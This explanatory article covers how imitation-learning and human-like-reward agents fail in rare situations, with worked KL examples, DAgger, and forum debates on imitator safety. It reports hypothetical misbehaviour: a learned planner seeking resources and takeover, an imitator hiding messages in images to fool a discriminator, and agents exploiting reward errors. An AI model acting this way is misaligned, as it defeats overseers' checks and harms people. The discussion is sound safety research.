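# How reinforcement-learning agents trained on human-like reward can behave erratically in extreme circumstances

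## Human-like rewards and situations outside the training data

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses an action from what it observes. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. For a robot vacuum cleaner, an episode lasts from when it leaves its dock until it returns. The reward might be a point for each square metre it cleans, minus a point for each chair leg it hits. The policy turns bumper and camera readings into motor commands. The robot learns a route round the sofa, without anyone programming it, because that route earns more points than the others.

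Imitation by supervised learning needs no reward. Engineers record what people did in many situations and train a model to predict the action from the situation, much as a phone keyboard learns from past messages which word tends to follow "see you". The people recorded are called demonstrators, and the trained model is called an imitator. The simplest version of the method is behaviour cloning.

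A human-like reward is a training signal that scores an agent by its resemblance to human conduct, or by a learned model of human judgement. It is appealing because reward and imitation each have a weakness that the other partly covers. Agents trained on reward alone can behave in ways no person would, such as spinning and shaking, which some researchers have tried to suppress with hand-written penalties. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) points out that such penalties take a lot of work, and that imitation, the obvious alternative, often performs only as well as its demonstrations allow.

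The data behind a human-like reward signal come mostly from ordinary situations. Situations that appear rarely or never in the data are outside the training distribution. An agent is in an extreme circumstance when it faces one of these situations and a wrong action would be harmful.

### Three human-like rewards

One option is to score the agent with a discriminator, a classifier that takes in a piece of behaviour and outputs the probability D that it came from a demonstrator and not from the agent. In the form that *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) gives as an example, the reward is −ln(1 − D). That comes to 0.69 when the classifier cannot tell, 2.3 when it is 90% sure of a person, and 4.6 at 99%. Training alternates between the two networks, so the agent earns its reward by fooling a classifier that keeps improving. (Most current code labels the person 1 and the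 agent 0. The original algorithm did the reverse, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes, which is worth knowing when reading older papers.)

Engineers can instead train an imitator first, then reward the agent for a task while penalizing it for departing from the imitator's probabilities. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) does this for a board game of alliances and betrayals. A coefficient λ sets the size of the penalty. A large λ keeps the agent close to the imitator, while λ = 0 leaves only the game's reward. Starting the agent as an imitator and letting it play against itself without the penalty was not enough, because its play still moved away from strategies that work with human partners. The penalty does not have to make an agent weak. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay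 with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reports agents for chess, Go, Hanabi and Diplomacy that were both more human-like and closer to expert strength than pure imitators. Language models use the same method. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) described all cutting-edge language models of the time as reinforcement-learning agents penalized for departing from a purely predictive model.

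The remaining option is a reward model, a network that learns from human ratings or comparisons to predict how people would score an output. An agent maximises this score by producing what the network predicts people would approve of, which need not be what people would do themselves.

### Acting changes which situations an agent meets

An imitator can predict human drivers' actions well on recordings and still drive badly. In a recording, the human driver's actions determine each new situation, whatever the model predicts, whereas a model in control faces situations produced by its own actions. If it steers slightly too far right, the car ends up nearer the kerb than any recorded driver took it. The model has little data for that position, so its next action is less reliable and the error can grow, a problem known as compounding error.

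*Learning An Active Inference Model of Driver Perception and Control* (2023) tests car-following models offline and online. In the offline test, each model predicts the driver's next acceleration from held-out recordings. In the online test, it controls a simulated car behind a lead vehicle that replays a recorded trajectory, so its own actions can carry it into situations that its training data do not cover. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) compared the two kinds of test in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* and found that offline prediction error did not necessarily track driving quality. Two models with identical error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Choosing better validation data and a better metric improved the correlation considerably, so offline tests are weak but still useful.

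Human-like reward partly solves this problem. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trains a driving agent for 20 billion steps in simulated traffic and penalises it for departing from an imitator, a model trained only on logged human driving. The penalty applies in the situations the agent itself reaches, not in the logged ones, so the agent gets a signal wherever it goes. But in a situation that no recorded driver met, the imitator can only guess, and the penalty still pulls the agent towards that guess.

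### KL divergence, and why its direction matters

The usual measure of departure from an imitator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence from P to Q is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because each outcome is weighted by its probability under the first distribution, P (*f-GAIL*, 2020). An outcome with zero probability under P therefore adds nothing to the sum, however likely it is under Q.

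Suppose a lorry stands across the road. The imitator brakes with probability 0.99 and keeps its speed with probability 0.01. The agent does each with probability 0.5.

KL(agent‖imitator) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ −0.342 + 1.956 ≈ 1.61

KL(imitator‖agent) = 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.676 − 0.039 ≈ 0.64

The gap widens as the imitator becomes surer that one does not drive into lorries:

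| Imitator's probability of keeping speed | KL(agent‖imitator) | KL(imitator‖agent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.0001 | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.69 |

When the penalty is written with the agent first, it is unlimited for an agent that does something the imitator never does. When the imitator is written first, the penalty for the same reckless agent levels off at ln 2, and it is unlimited only for an agent that never does something the imitator does. The Diplomacy agent's penalty puts the agent first and the driving agent's penalty puts the imitator first, so "stay close to people" means something different in the two systems.

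Behaviour cloning minimises KL(people‖learner). Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, show what can go wrong with a tree in the road that demonstrators pass on the left half the time and on the right the other half. Their learner can represent only a single bell curve of fixed width over its actions. To avoid the infinite charge for omitting either side, the best curve sits in the middle, and the car frequently hits the tree. Reverse the direction and the learner picks one side and stays there. The example depends on a learner too simple to hold two peaks, since a flexible enough policy could match the demonstrators exactly and score zero both ways. Outside the training distribution, though, no policy can count on an exact match, and the direction matters again. (For training with a discriminator the literature is less settled. Ke and colleagues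 class it with behaviour cloning as a method that spreads over all the options, while *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) finds it more inclined to pick one.)

Cohen and colleagues also prove that, because of this asymmetry, an agent can be infinitely far from people even when it is very close to an imitator that models people very well. Suppose people always brake for the lorry, but the imitator is not certain of this and gives keeping speed a probability of 0.001. KL(people‖imitator) is then about 0.001, which is a very good fit. An agent that copies the imitator exactly is at distance zero from it, but one time in a thousand it keeps speed, which no person ever does, so KL(agent‖people) is infinite. Imitation training makes only KL(people‖imitator) small, whereas safety depends on KL(agent‖people), which nobody can compute without knowing what people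 would do.

### Three ways to fail in an extreme circumstance

Picture a car whose tyre bursts at motorway speed, under the control of an agent with a human-like reward.

The imitator may not match people in situations outside its training data. If the recordings contain no burst tyres, the imitator still outputs probabilities for what to do after one, but nothing ties them to what a driver would do. Cohen and colleagues argue that in new settings an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every hypothesis the data leave open, must keep meaningful probability on actions the demonstrator would never take, because the data do not rule them out. Real networks often have the opposite problem and are too confident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes speech recognisers that learned from clean recordings, did very poorly on noisy ones, and remained highly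 confident in their mistakes, which makes such mistakes harder to detect. The paper also gives the hypothetical example of an office-cleaning robot that meets its first pet and tries to wash it with soap.

In situations outside the training data, the learned reward may be wrong, and training may steer the agent towards the error. A discriminator or reward model still assigns a score to driving with a burst tyre, by extrapolation. Scattered errors in that score would do limited harm if the agent met them at random, but reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever scores well, so it tends to favour the strange manoeuvres that the model overrates most. Amodei and colleagues distinguish accidents caused by a wrong objective, which would happen even with perfect learning and infinite data, from accidents caused by too little data. With a learned reward the two overlap, because missing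 data in the reward model gives the policy a wrong objective. This failure requires the agent to meet such situations, or similar enough ones, during training. If a tyre first bursts after training has ended, training cannot have exploited the reward's error about it, though habits rewarded in other situations may still carry over.

An agent can also behave badly because it accurately copies people who behave badly. Suppose the recordings contain plenty of burst tyres, and most of the drivers brake hard and spin. A perfect imitator also spins, and a discriminator rates the spin as fully human. More data of the same kind would only make the copy more exact, whereas in the other two cases data from burst tyres would help. We can distinguish a poor copy from an accurate copy of bad behaviour only if we know what people did in the same emergency, and there is often little data on rare emergencies.

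### Erratic behaviour and competent pursuit of a wrong goal

Behaviour is erratic when it does not suit the situation and nobody could have predicted it from how the agent behaved in training. An agent that competently pursues a wrong goal is not erratic in this sense. Its actions across many situations serve one purpose that its designers did not intend, so an observer who has worked out that purpose can predict what the agent will do next.

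In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured a related distinction. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into squared bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which is the variation between runs. They call the share of error due to variance error-incoherence. It is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 for a model whose errors are all inconsistent. On science questions, software repair and safety questionnaires, this share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The frontier models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025, so the size of the effect in newer systems remains an open question.

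Their measure also does not fully capture erratic behaviour in an emergency. An agent that swerves into the barrier every time a tyre bursts has no variance, so its error counts as pure bias, even if nothing in its record on ordinary roads predicted the swerve. Detecting this kind of failure requires comparing the agent's behaviour inside and outside the training distribution. An agent that has found a mistake in its learned reward may also exploit it very consistently, which looks much more like competent pursuit of a wrong goal than like an accident.

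### The worry about extremes in "Just Imitate Humans?"

*Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises the doubt about people themselves. The opening post proposes to put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them images, videos and other material, record what they type, and learn the group's policy. The plan is to freeze the imitation once it is good enough and run many copies much faster than a person thinks, in the hope that they could prevent anyone from building a dangerous general AI. The post suggests that this seems safe with enough recorded interaction.

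One commenter replied that imitating humans is "both hard and dangerous", arguing that people are reasonably benign while they hold little power over others but quickly turn against them in unusual cases or once they gain power. The commenter expected the imitations to form a clique hostile to actual humans. Another participant shared the concern about extreme or unusual circumstances, credited it to a user called shminux, and had developed it elsewhere under the name "human safety problems". A further objection was that the plan itself creates extreme circumstances, because an imitation that can copy itself, speeds up with more hardware and cannot get a hug is far from anything the household recorded. Somebody also suggested that the imitations might realise what they were and panic, though nobody in the thread offered experimental evidence for any of these concerns.

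Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the best counterargument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that seized control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, easy to tell from a person, and training strongly discourages such errors. This argument about extinction seems fairly strong because it only requires the imitator not to be wildly wrong. It is much less reassuring about smaller disasters, such as a car spinning after a burst tyre, because many human drivers would spin too and an accurate imitator could do the same. Cohen and Hutter also limit their claim to supervised imitation, in which the system has no reward to maximise. In the 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues argue that once a capable agent does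 maximise a reward, closeness to an imitator no longer reliably restrains it.

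## A robot that matches people best by failing

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano examined pure imitation. The simplest imitator he describes is a "copycat", which predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. The appeal is that a copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do. If the user wouldn't plot to take over the world, neither would the copycat, and nobody has to define what counts as a plot.

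Christiano thinks several obvious objections have answers. A person cannot be in a robot's situation, but she can operate the robot by remote control, so that her commands have the same format as the robot's own. If she is worse at the task than ordinary control software, the AI can imitate a person who has help from another AI, for example one that handles the basic motions while she combines them. Predicting a person may also seem a roundabout way to stack blocks, but the predictor can use a planning algorithm internally to guess which plan she will follow.

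Christiano's main worry is that the copycat may be unable to do what its user would do, which leaves unclear what it should do instead. A machine may be far better than people at some things and unable to match them at others, and he expects most realistic systems to be unable to mimic people exactly in any rich domain.

### The block-stacking robot

In Christiano's example, a person trains a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials, she stacks them in about 3 seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot cannot work that fast. It can either stack the blocks in 10 seconds or fail in a way that looks almost exactly like her failures.

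Christiano claims that, under many natural definitions of the best imitation, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. The definitions he mentions use the probability that the robot and the person do the same thing, the KL divergence between their behaviours, and the difficulty of telling them apart. He gives no calculation, but the example is small enough to check by hand.

Let f be the share of trials in which the robot fails, and treat its collapses as identical to the person's. Her probabilities of a fast stack, a slow stack and a collapse are 0.95, 0 and 0.05. The robot's are 0, 1 − f and f.

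| Robot's failure rate f | Chance both do the same | KL(robot‖human) | KL(human‖robot) | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Best discriminator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | infinite | infinite | 0.693 | 100% |
| 5% | 0.25% | infinite | infinite | 0.658 | 97.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | infinite | infinite | 0.609 | 97.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 3.00 | infinite | 0.593 | 97.5% |

In independent trials, the robot and the person do the same thing only when both fail, which has probability 0.05 · f, so the robot matches her best by always failing. The match rate is a poor measure of imitation even for a robot with all of her abilities, because that robot would match her in 90.5% of trials if it copied her failure rate and in 95% if it never failed.

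With the robot written first, the KL divergence is

KL(robot‖human) = f · ln(f/0.05) + (1 − f) · ln((1 − f)/0)

The second term is infinite unless f = 1, because the person never stacks slowly. Even one slow success in a million trials makes the divergence infinite. At f = 1 the term vanishes and the divergence is ln 20, about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so a robot that minimises the divergence never stacks anything.

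If the person's distribution comes first in the divergence, the sum contains 0.95 · ln(0.95/0), which is infinite whatever the robot does. Strictly speaking, Christiano's claim fails here, because every robot is equally bad. But behaviour cloning minimises this version, and a neural network rarely gives an outcome a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the robot's model always reserves a probability of 0.001 for the fast stack. The divergence is then about 6.51 if the model puts 5% on collapse and the rest on slow stacks, and about 6.36 if it puts all the rest on collapse. Slow stacks never appear in her record, so moving probability from them to collapse lowers the divergence, and constant failure is again the best match.

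The Jensen–Shannon divergence is one measure of how hard it is to tell the two apart. It averages the two distributions into a mixture, takes the KL divergence from each to the mixture, and averages the results. It cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693. In this example it falls steadily as the robot fails more often, so the robot that always fails is again the closest match.

The accuracy of the best discriminator gives a different answer. Suppose it sees equal numbers of trials from each of them. It can label every fast stack "person" and every slow stack "robot" without error. If the robot fails more often than the person does, the discriminator should also label every collapse "robot", and it is then wrong only about her own collapses, which make up 2.5% of all trials. That figure is the same for a robot that fails half the time and one that always fails. Accuracy therefore rules out a robot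 that fails less than 5% of the time but does not single out constant failure. (A discriminator used in training usually minimises a logarithmic loss. Its lowest possible loss is ln 2 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so by that standard the robot that always fails is the hardest to detect.)

Anybody would notice a robot that drops the blocks every time, but they would notice a slow one just as quickly. After two trials, the best guess is right about 99.9% of the time in either case.

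Christiano's claim mostly holds, with accuracy as the clear exception. The robot its owner would want, which stacks the blocks every time, doesn't score best on any measure in the table. As Christiano points out, the person never does what the robot should do here.

This robot is hypothetical, and a real system is unlikely to have such an all-or-nothing gap in ability. The example is still useful because the failure does not come from missing data, and even a million more recordings of the same person would not change any number in the table.

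Engineers would notice on the first day if a robot always failed, but they could easily miss one that loses the ability to match people only in rare conditions. For example, a robot might copy the person perfectly on dry blocks but be unable to stack wet ones at her speed, and so always drop them. If one trial in a thousand involves wet blocks, its overall failure rate rises from 5% to about 5.1%.

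### Catching a bad imitation

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares two ways to train a model to answer questions as a person would. One is to train it against a discriminator. Suppose people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they are given and the imitator cannot. Checking a finished grid is easy, so the discriminator catches the wrong solutions and the engineers learn that the imitation is bad. That is useful, but it does not enable the imitator to solve Sudoku, just as a discriminator with 97.5% accuracy does not make a robot's arm faster.

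Other differences are harder to detect. In the second example, people always respond with photos of cat drawings, while the imitator responds with similar photos that contain hidden messages. If the discriminator cannot detect the messages, it classifies the photos as human, and training does nothing to remove the messages. A high rate of fooling the discriminator therefore shows only that the imitation is good in the respects the discriminator can check.

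In the alternative, called retrodiction, the model outputs a distribution over possible answers, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. A better average score over many questions means a smaller KL(human‖imitator). Hiding messages in photos doesn't improve the score, because any probability the model gives to doctored photos is unavailable for the photos people really produce.

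But the score does not show how good the imitation is in absolute terms. Assigning a one-in-a-million probability to a person's answer is terrible for a Sudoku with a single solution but excellent for a paragraph of prose. Unless an engineer knows how predictable people's answers to a question are, they cannot tell whether a low score comes from a bad model or from variation in human answers. Arbital adds that some behaviour might take little computation to imitate but a lot to model with explicit probabilities, in which case retrodiction may fail where training against a discriminator would succeed.

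### Possible repairs

One repair is to use a measure that accounts for how similar outcomes are, such as the Wasserstein distance. It is the least movement of probability between outcomes needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving probability between more different outcomes counts for more. Unlike the measures above, it can reflect the fact that a slow stack is more like a fast stack than a collapse is.

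Suppose an engineer sets the distance between a fast and a slow stack at 1, and the distance between a collapse and either kind of stack at 5. The robot that always fails is then 4.75 away from the person. One that always stacks slowly is 1.2 away, and one that stacks slowly but fails 5% of the time is 0.95 away. Constant failure is no longer the closest match, but the closest of these three robots still fails in one trial out of twenty because the person does. The engineer also has to choose the distances, which is easy for blocks but much harder for written answers or for emergencies that nobody has thought of.

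Christiano falls back on maximisation, even where the aim is to imitate. The robot could infer what the person is trying to achieve and pursue that (inverse reinforcement learning). Or it could maximise a score from a rater who judges how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. A sensible rater would prefer a slow stack to a collapse, so this robot would stack the blocks every time. Christiano describes maximisation as the only response researchers really understood when he wrote. But the robot now does whatever scores highest, including anything the rater has misjudged, and the simple assurance that copying offered no longer applies. He therefore still thought it was worth trying to fix direct imitation.

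In another Arbital essay, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he tries to fix this by changing what the person does while keeping the same measure. Hugh, a human, has to complete the task every time, and within that limit he tries to look like the machine. Arthur, the machine, tries to look like Hugh. Eva, a second AI system, sees both performances and guesses which is which.

When stacking the blocks, Hugh would slow down to 10 seconds and never let the pile fall, so a collapse would immediately give Arthur away. Arthur's best option is now to stack slowly, as its owner wanted. Christiano also expects this scheme to be safer than maximisation, because Arthur only tries to win a guessing game and all the effort to achieve something in the world comes from Hugh.

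The scheme works only for tasks that both can do in the same way. In the essay's example, Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, so together they cannot move at all. Hugh also has to understand Eva's judgements well enough to adapt to them. This is a serious limit in an emergency, because a driver cannot demonstrate a machine-friendly way to handle a burst tyre unless somebody has thought to include burst tyres in the training.

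### Does an ideal predictor avoid the problem?

Michael Cohen, who started the discussion *Just Imitate Humans?*, replied to both essays there. He did not see why a good approximation to ideal prediction would go wrong, since it works by reducing KL(human‖imitator). He thought the robot could fail because it had too few samples or a bad approximation, but that otherwise it would learn every human skill it was able to learn. He regarded the complaint that the robot should just stack the blocks as a wish for safe general AI, which would be better than imitation if anybody had it. He thought a compromise between imitation and maximisation might combine the disadvantages of both, or at least do no better than imitation.

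Cohen is right about an imitator that can represent what the person does. As it gets more data, its probabilities approach hers, the infinite terms never appear, and it stacks the blocks fast in 95% of trials. But his reply does not apply to the robot in the example, because failing is the only thing she does that it can also do, and it learns that perfectly well. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether real imitators will be more like the ideal predictor or the robot.

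A robot trained to imitate a person may fall short because its network is too small, training stops at a mediocre solution, or it has worse hands. A forum user called Eli quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that "exact imitation is a bigger ask than superior capability". Yudkowsky's example is that building a program that beats the Go master Shusaku is easier than building one whose games a scholar could not tell from Shusaku's. Similarly, a person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. Christiano's proposal to imitate a person who has AI assistants also makes the target harder to match, because the person can do more with the assistants than alone.

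An imitator can also ask its demonstrator for help while it is running. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) study such an imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control throughout, there is an upper bound on its probability with the imitator in control. The queries rapidly become rarer. The bound is more useful for unfamiliar situations than an argument about average accuracy, but it depends on the demonstrator being available to answer, and there is no time to ask when a car's tyre bursts at motorway speed. The bound also offers little protection against things the demonstrator does often, such as dropping blocks in one trial out of twenty.

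### An imitator that plans too well

The block-stacking robot lacks an ability that people have, but David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries about the reverse, an imitator with an ability people lack. If a flexible model that favours simple explanations is trained on human decisions, it should come to approximate the process that produced them, which involves planning. But the approximation will probably not be exact. The system could then plan towards aims people do not share, and would probably have reasons to gain resources and influence along the way.

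His example is a person who plans only a limited number of steps ahead, or who cares only up to a point how much she gets. The imitator might learn her planning without the limit. For example, a warehouse manager might order whatever will make the most profit this quarter. "Order whatever will make the most profit" is a shorter rule, and on most days it produces the same orders. The two rules lead to different orders when a purchase would lose money this quarter but corner the market in ten years. If the records contain no such purchase, the imitator cannot tell from them which rule the manager follows.

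Krueger was quite uncertain how much this matters. He noted that the errors might be harmless and that engineers might be able to choose models that cannot plan this way.

Cohen read the argument as a worry about human-like planning with slightly wrong goals. Krueger clarified in *Just Imitate Humans?* that he meant superhuman planning, which he expected to be simpler to learn. Cohen answered that the data would quickly rule out the hypothesis that the person is a superhuman planner with some goal, because such a planner would attempt takeovers and similar schemes, which the person never does. Krueger called this "a very good argument" but was unsure how decisive it was, because neural networks may learn in sudden steps. A network could learn to plan before it learned the human limits on planning, and it might be dangerous in between.

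Cohen returned to the question with Marcus Hutter in a paper that *AI Magazine* published in November 2025. Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's argument in four steps:

1. "Accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would".
2. An imitator will at some point find that the first idea is the simplest description of some human actions.
3. In similar contexts it will therefore act optimally and not as a person would.
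4. The optimal way to accomplish almost anything involves taking control of humanity.

They reject the second and third steps. No human action, not even agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, looks like the work of a planner who would take over the world just to be sure of success. An imitator also has to fit all of its data, and a model that acts like a person in most contexts but like an optimal planner in a few special ones would be more complicated than one that always acts like a person. People would also struggle to assemble a dataset of purely optimal actions, because they generally cannot recognise them.

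They also consider a version that they do not attribute to Krueger, in which a learner settles on a wrong explanation because it is close to the right one. A planner without a time limit differs only slightly from a planner with one. They reply that training scores an explanation by how well it fits the data, and that an advanced learner would probably make the small change needed to improve the fit.

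This reply works only if the data include cases where the two explanations differ. Krueger's argument requires that the difference does not appear in the records, or at least has not been learned when someone starts using the system. It also requires the error to produce a planner that is more ambitious than people and able to act on that ambition. Cohen and Hutter's argument requires a learner good enough to notice the difference, data in which it appears, and demonstrators who would not themselves cause extinction.

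The data probably do reveal extreme ambitions. In a forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a participant named Matthew objected that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so the historical record is weak evidence of what people would do with that power. This is a fair criticism of their appeal to history, but it is less damaging to their answer to Krueger. The person at the keyboard had the same keys available as the imitator does, and a vastly better planner with unlimited ambitions would have pressed different ones. However, the records may never contain a case that exposes small departures, such as the warehouse purchase.

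Matthew agreed that imitators are probably safe, but his reason was that he doubted imitation would give them enormous powers. Another participant replied that very few people want unlimited power and that those who gain power usually do so gradually, so a good imitator would do the same. Matthew was not persuaded, because he thought well over a tenth of people might take ten trillion dollars without broad consent if they could. Even if he is right, it does not follow that those people would want everybody dead, so his objection is stronger against the claim about control than against the claim about extinction.

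A third participant, Geoffrey, objected that some people want human extinction, or the death of much of humanity, and that somebody could train an imitator on them. The reply was that the most capable models are expensive and imitate a broad range of people, and that calling for extinction is different from being willing to cause it. That seems reasonable for the leading models, although it depends on who trains them and on what data. No experiment settles this, because the exchange concerns systems more capable than those people could test.

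None of these defences covers the block-stacking robot. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is only about extinction, so it would hold even if the robot dropped every block. Their argument also doesn't cover imitators that are trained further on a reward, such as the language models that Cohen and colleagues describe. Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement-learning agents trained to be as competent as possible much more dangerous than supervised imitators.

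## Driving learned from people and rare road situations

The block-stacking robot fails because it cannot do what the person does. A car that imitates a human driver can steer, accelerate and brake as the driver does, but its errors can still compound and take it off course, because careful drivers' recordings include very few views of the road from the wrong position.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a simple model to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. The model learned to predict a human player's joystick position from a shrunken screen image. Training on more of the player's laps did not make the kart fall off less often, because her laps were all very similar and an extra one added little information about how to recover from a mistake.

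A similar problem occurred in Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The imitator often got stuck right against an obstacle because no recording showed how to get away.

### How one mistake can ruin a drive

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that an imitation learner's total error can grow with the square of the length of the task.

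Suppose a drive has T steps and each wrong action costs one point. The human driver makes no mistakes. At each step, in the situations she meets, the imitator chooses a wrong action with probability ε. We can find an upper limit on its expected cost by counting from the first mistake:

1. Until its first mistake, the imitator has done exactly what the driver would have done, so it is still in situations that she meets. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε.
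2. After that mistake, ε no longer tells us how accurate the imitator is. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, so a first mistake at step t costs at most T − t + 1 points.
3. Adding this up over all the steps gives ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2.

At an error rate of 0.001 over 500 steps (100 seconds of driving at the kart's five decisions per second), the limit is 0.001 × 500 × 501/2, or about 125 points. If mistakes did not compound, the expected loss would be only 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 points. Doubling the drive to 1,000 steps would roughly quadruple the limit but only double the loss without compounding.

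The limit in the published theorem is T²ε, which is 250 points here. It is higher because the theorem allows the error rate to vary between steps as long as it averages ε. For example, an imitator might be wrong half the time at the first step and never again in situations the driver meets, which still averages 0.001 over 500 steps. If that one mistake ruins the whole drive, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 500 = 250 points, so the limit cannot be lowered without further assumptions.

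Most mistakes on real roads are less serious because a driver can correct them. Ross and Bagnell's later paper with Gordon measures this with u, the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If ε is the imitator's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε. On a wide, empty road the expert might need ten steps to get back into lane, so u is about 10 and the limit is 5 points. On a mountain road with no barrier, one wrong action could end the drive, so u could be close to 500 and the same error rate would again give a limit of about 250.

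### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

The same paper introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which gathers training data from the situations the learner gets itself into:

1. The expert drives, and a first imitator learns from the recording.
2. The imitator drives, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action she would have taken.
3. Engineers add these labelled situations to the existing data and train a new imitator on all of it.
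4. They repeat the last two steps many times and keep the imitator that performs best in validation.

In the kart game, the policy trained with DAgger almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds of training and never fell off after 15. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell gradually hands control from the expert to a mixture of learned policies. The policy it trained still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

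With enough rounds and data, DAgger's extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate of the best available policy on all the situations collected, including those the imitators reached by mistake. This error rate may be higher than the original 0.001, because the imitator now has to learn to recover as well as drive normally.

DAgger is harder to use with real cars. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the expert has to give quick, mentally demanding commands without controlling the vehicle. In Mario, a planning program could label any situation automatically, but a person would have to judge the right steering angle for a car they aren't steering. Letting a half-trained imitator make mistakes on a public road would also be dangerous. And the expert labels only situations that the imitator reaches, so if no tyre bursts during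 training, the data still contain no advice about burst tyres.

Spencer and colleagues also describe how a car trained to imitate human drivers can brake for no good reason. A driver who is braking now was probably also braking a moment ago, so in recordings the previous action predicts the next one very well. An imitator that relies on this pattern may brake once by mistake and then keep braking because its previous action was to brake. Its error rate on recordings does little to reveal this problem, because the previous action there is always the human driver's.

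Whether an expert has to keep answering questions depends partly on which situations she visits. If the imitator can reproduce her driving exactly, more recordings are enough. If it cannot, but she occasionally visits every situation it reaches, plain imitation does at most TCuε worse than she does, where C is the largest ratio, across situations, of the imitator's visit frequency to hers. With u = 1 and C = 20, that is 10 points in the 500-step example. Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator to remove the factor C without asking the expert anything new. But if she never visits some of the situations the imitator reaches, C is infinite and the simulator method loses its guarantee. Emergencies are likely to include many such situations.

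### When the length of the drive stops mattering

The T² result suggests that long tasks are especially hard to imitate, but Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that under certain conditions a task's length does not affect how hard it is to imitate.

They consider the probability that the imitator departs from the expert at any point in a whole drive. Until the first departure, both are in the same situations, so this probability is the same whichever of them is driving. A low probability on the expert's drives therefore carries over to the imitator's own. To make it low, they train the imitator with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to the expert's action. With n recorded drives, the imitator's expected score then falls short of the expert's by at most

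8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the most points a whole drive can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With R = 1, a million possible policies, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 recorded drives, the limit is about 0.014, whether a drive has 500 steps or 5,000.

This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell, who take the error rate per step as given. A longer recording contains more of the expert's choices, so it can help the learner reach a lower error rate per step. If each step can earn a point, R equals T, and the shortfall can grow in proportion to T but not T². Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, a learner cannot in general improve on this by questioning the expert. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert did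 not grow with task length once they put the scores on a common scale.

The best results require an imitator that uses the same parameters throughout the drive and can represent the expert's policy, and an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. Human drivers vary, and when the expert varies, the shortfall generally shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. A car that receives only camera images also cannot exactly reproduce the behavior of a driver who pulls over because she hears a siren.

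Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem limits only the average shortfall across drives. Suppose one drive in 10,000 includes a burst tyre, and the imitator scores zero on every such drive but drives perfectly otherwise. Its average shortfall is at most 0.0001, far below the limit of 0.014. Although the theorem removes the penalty for long drives, it offers very little protection in rare emergencies.

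### Continuous steering

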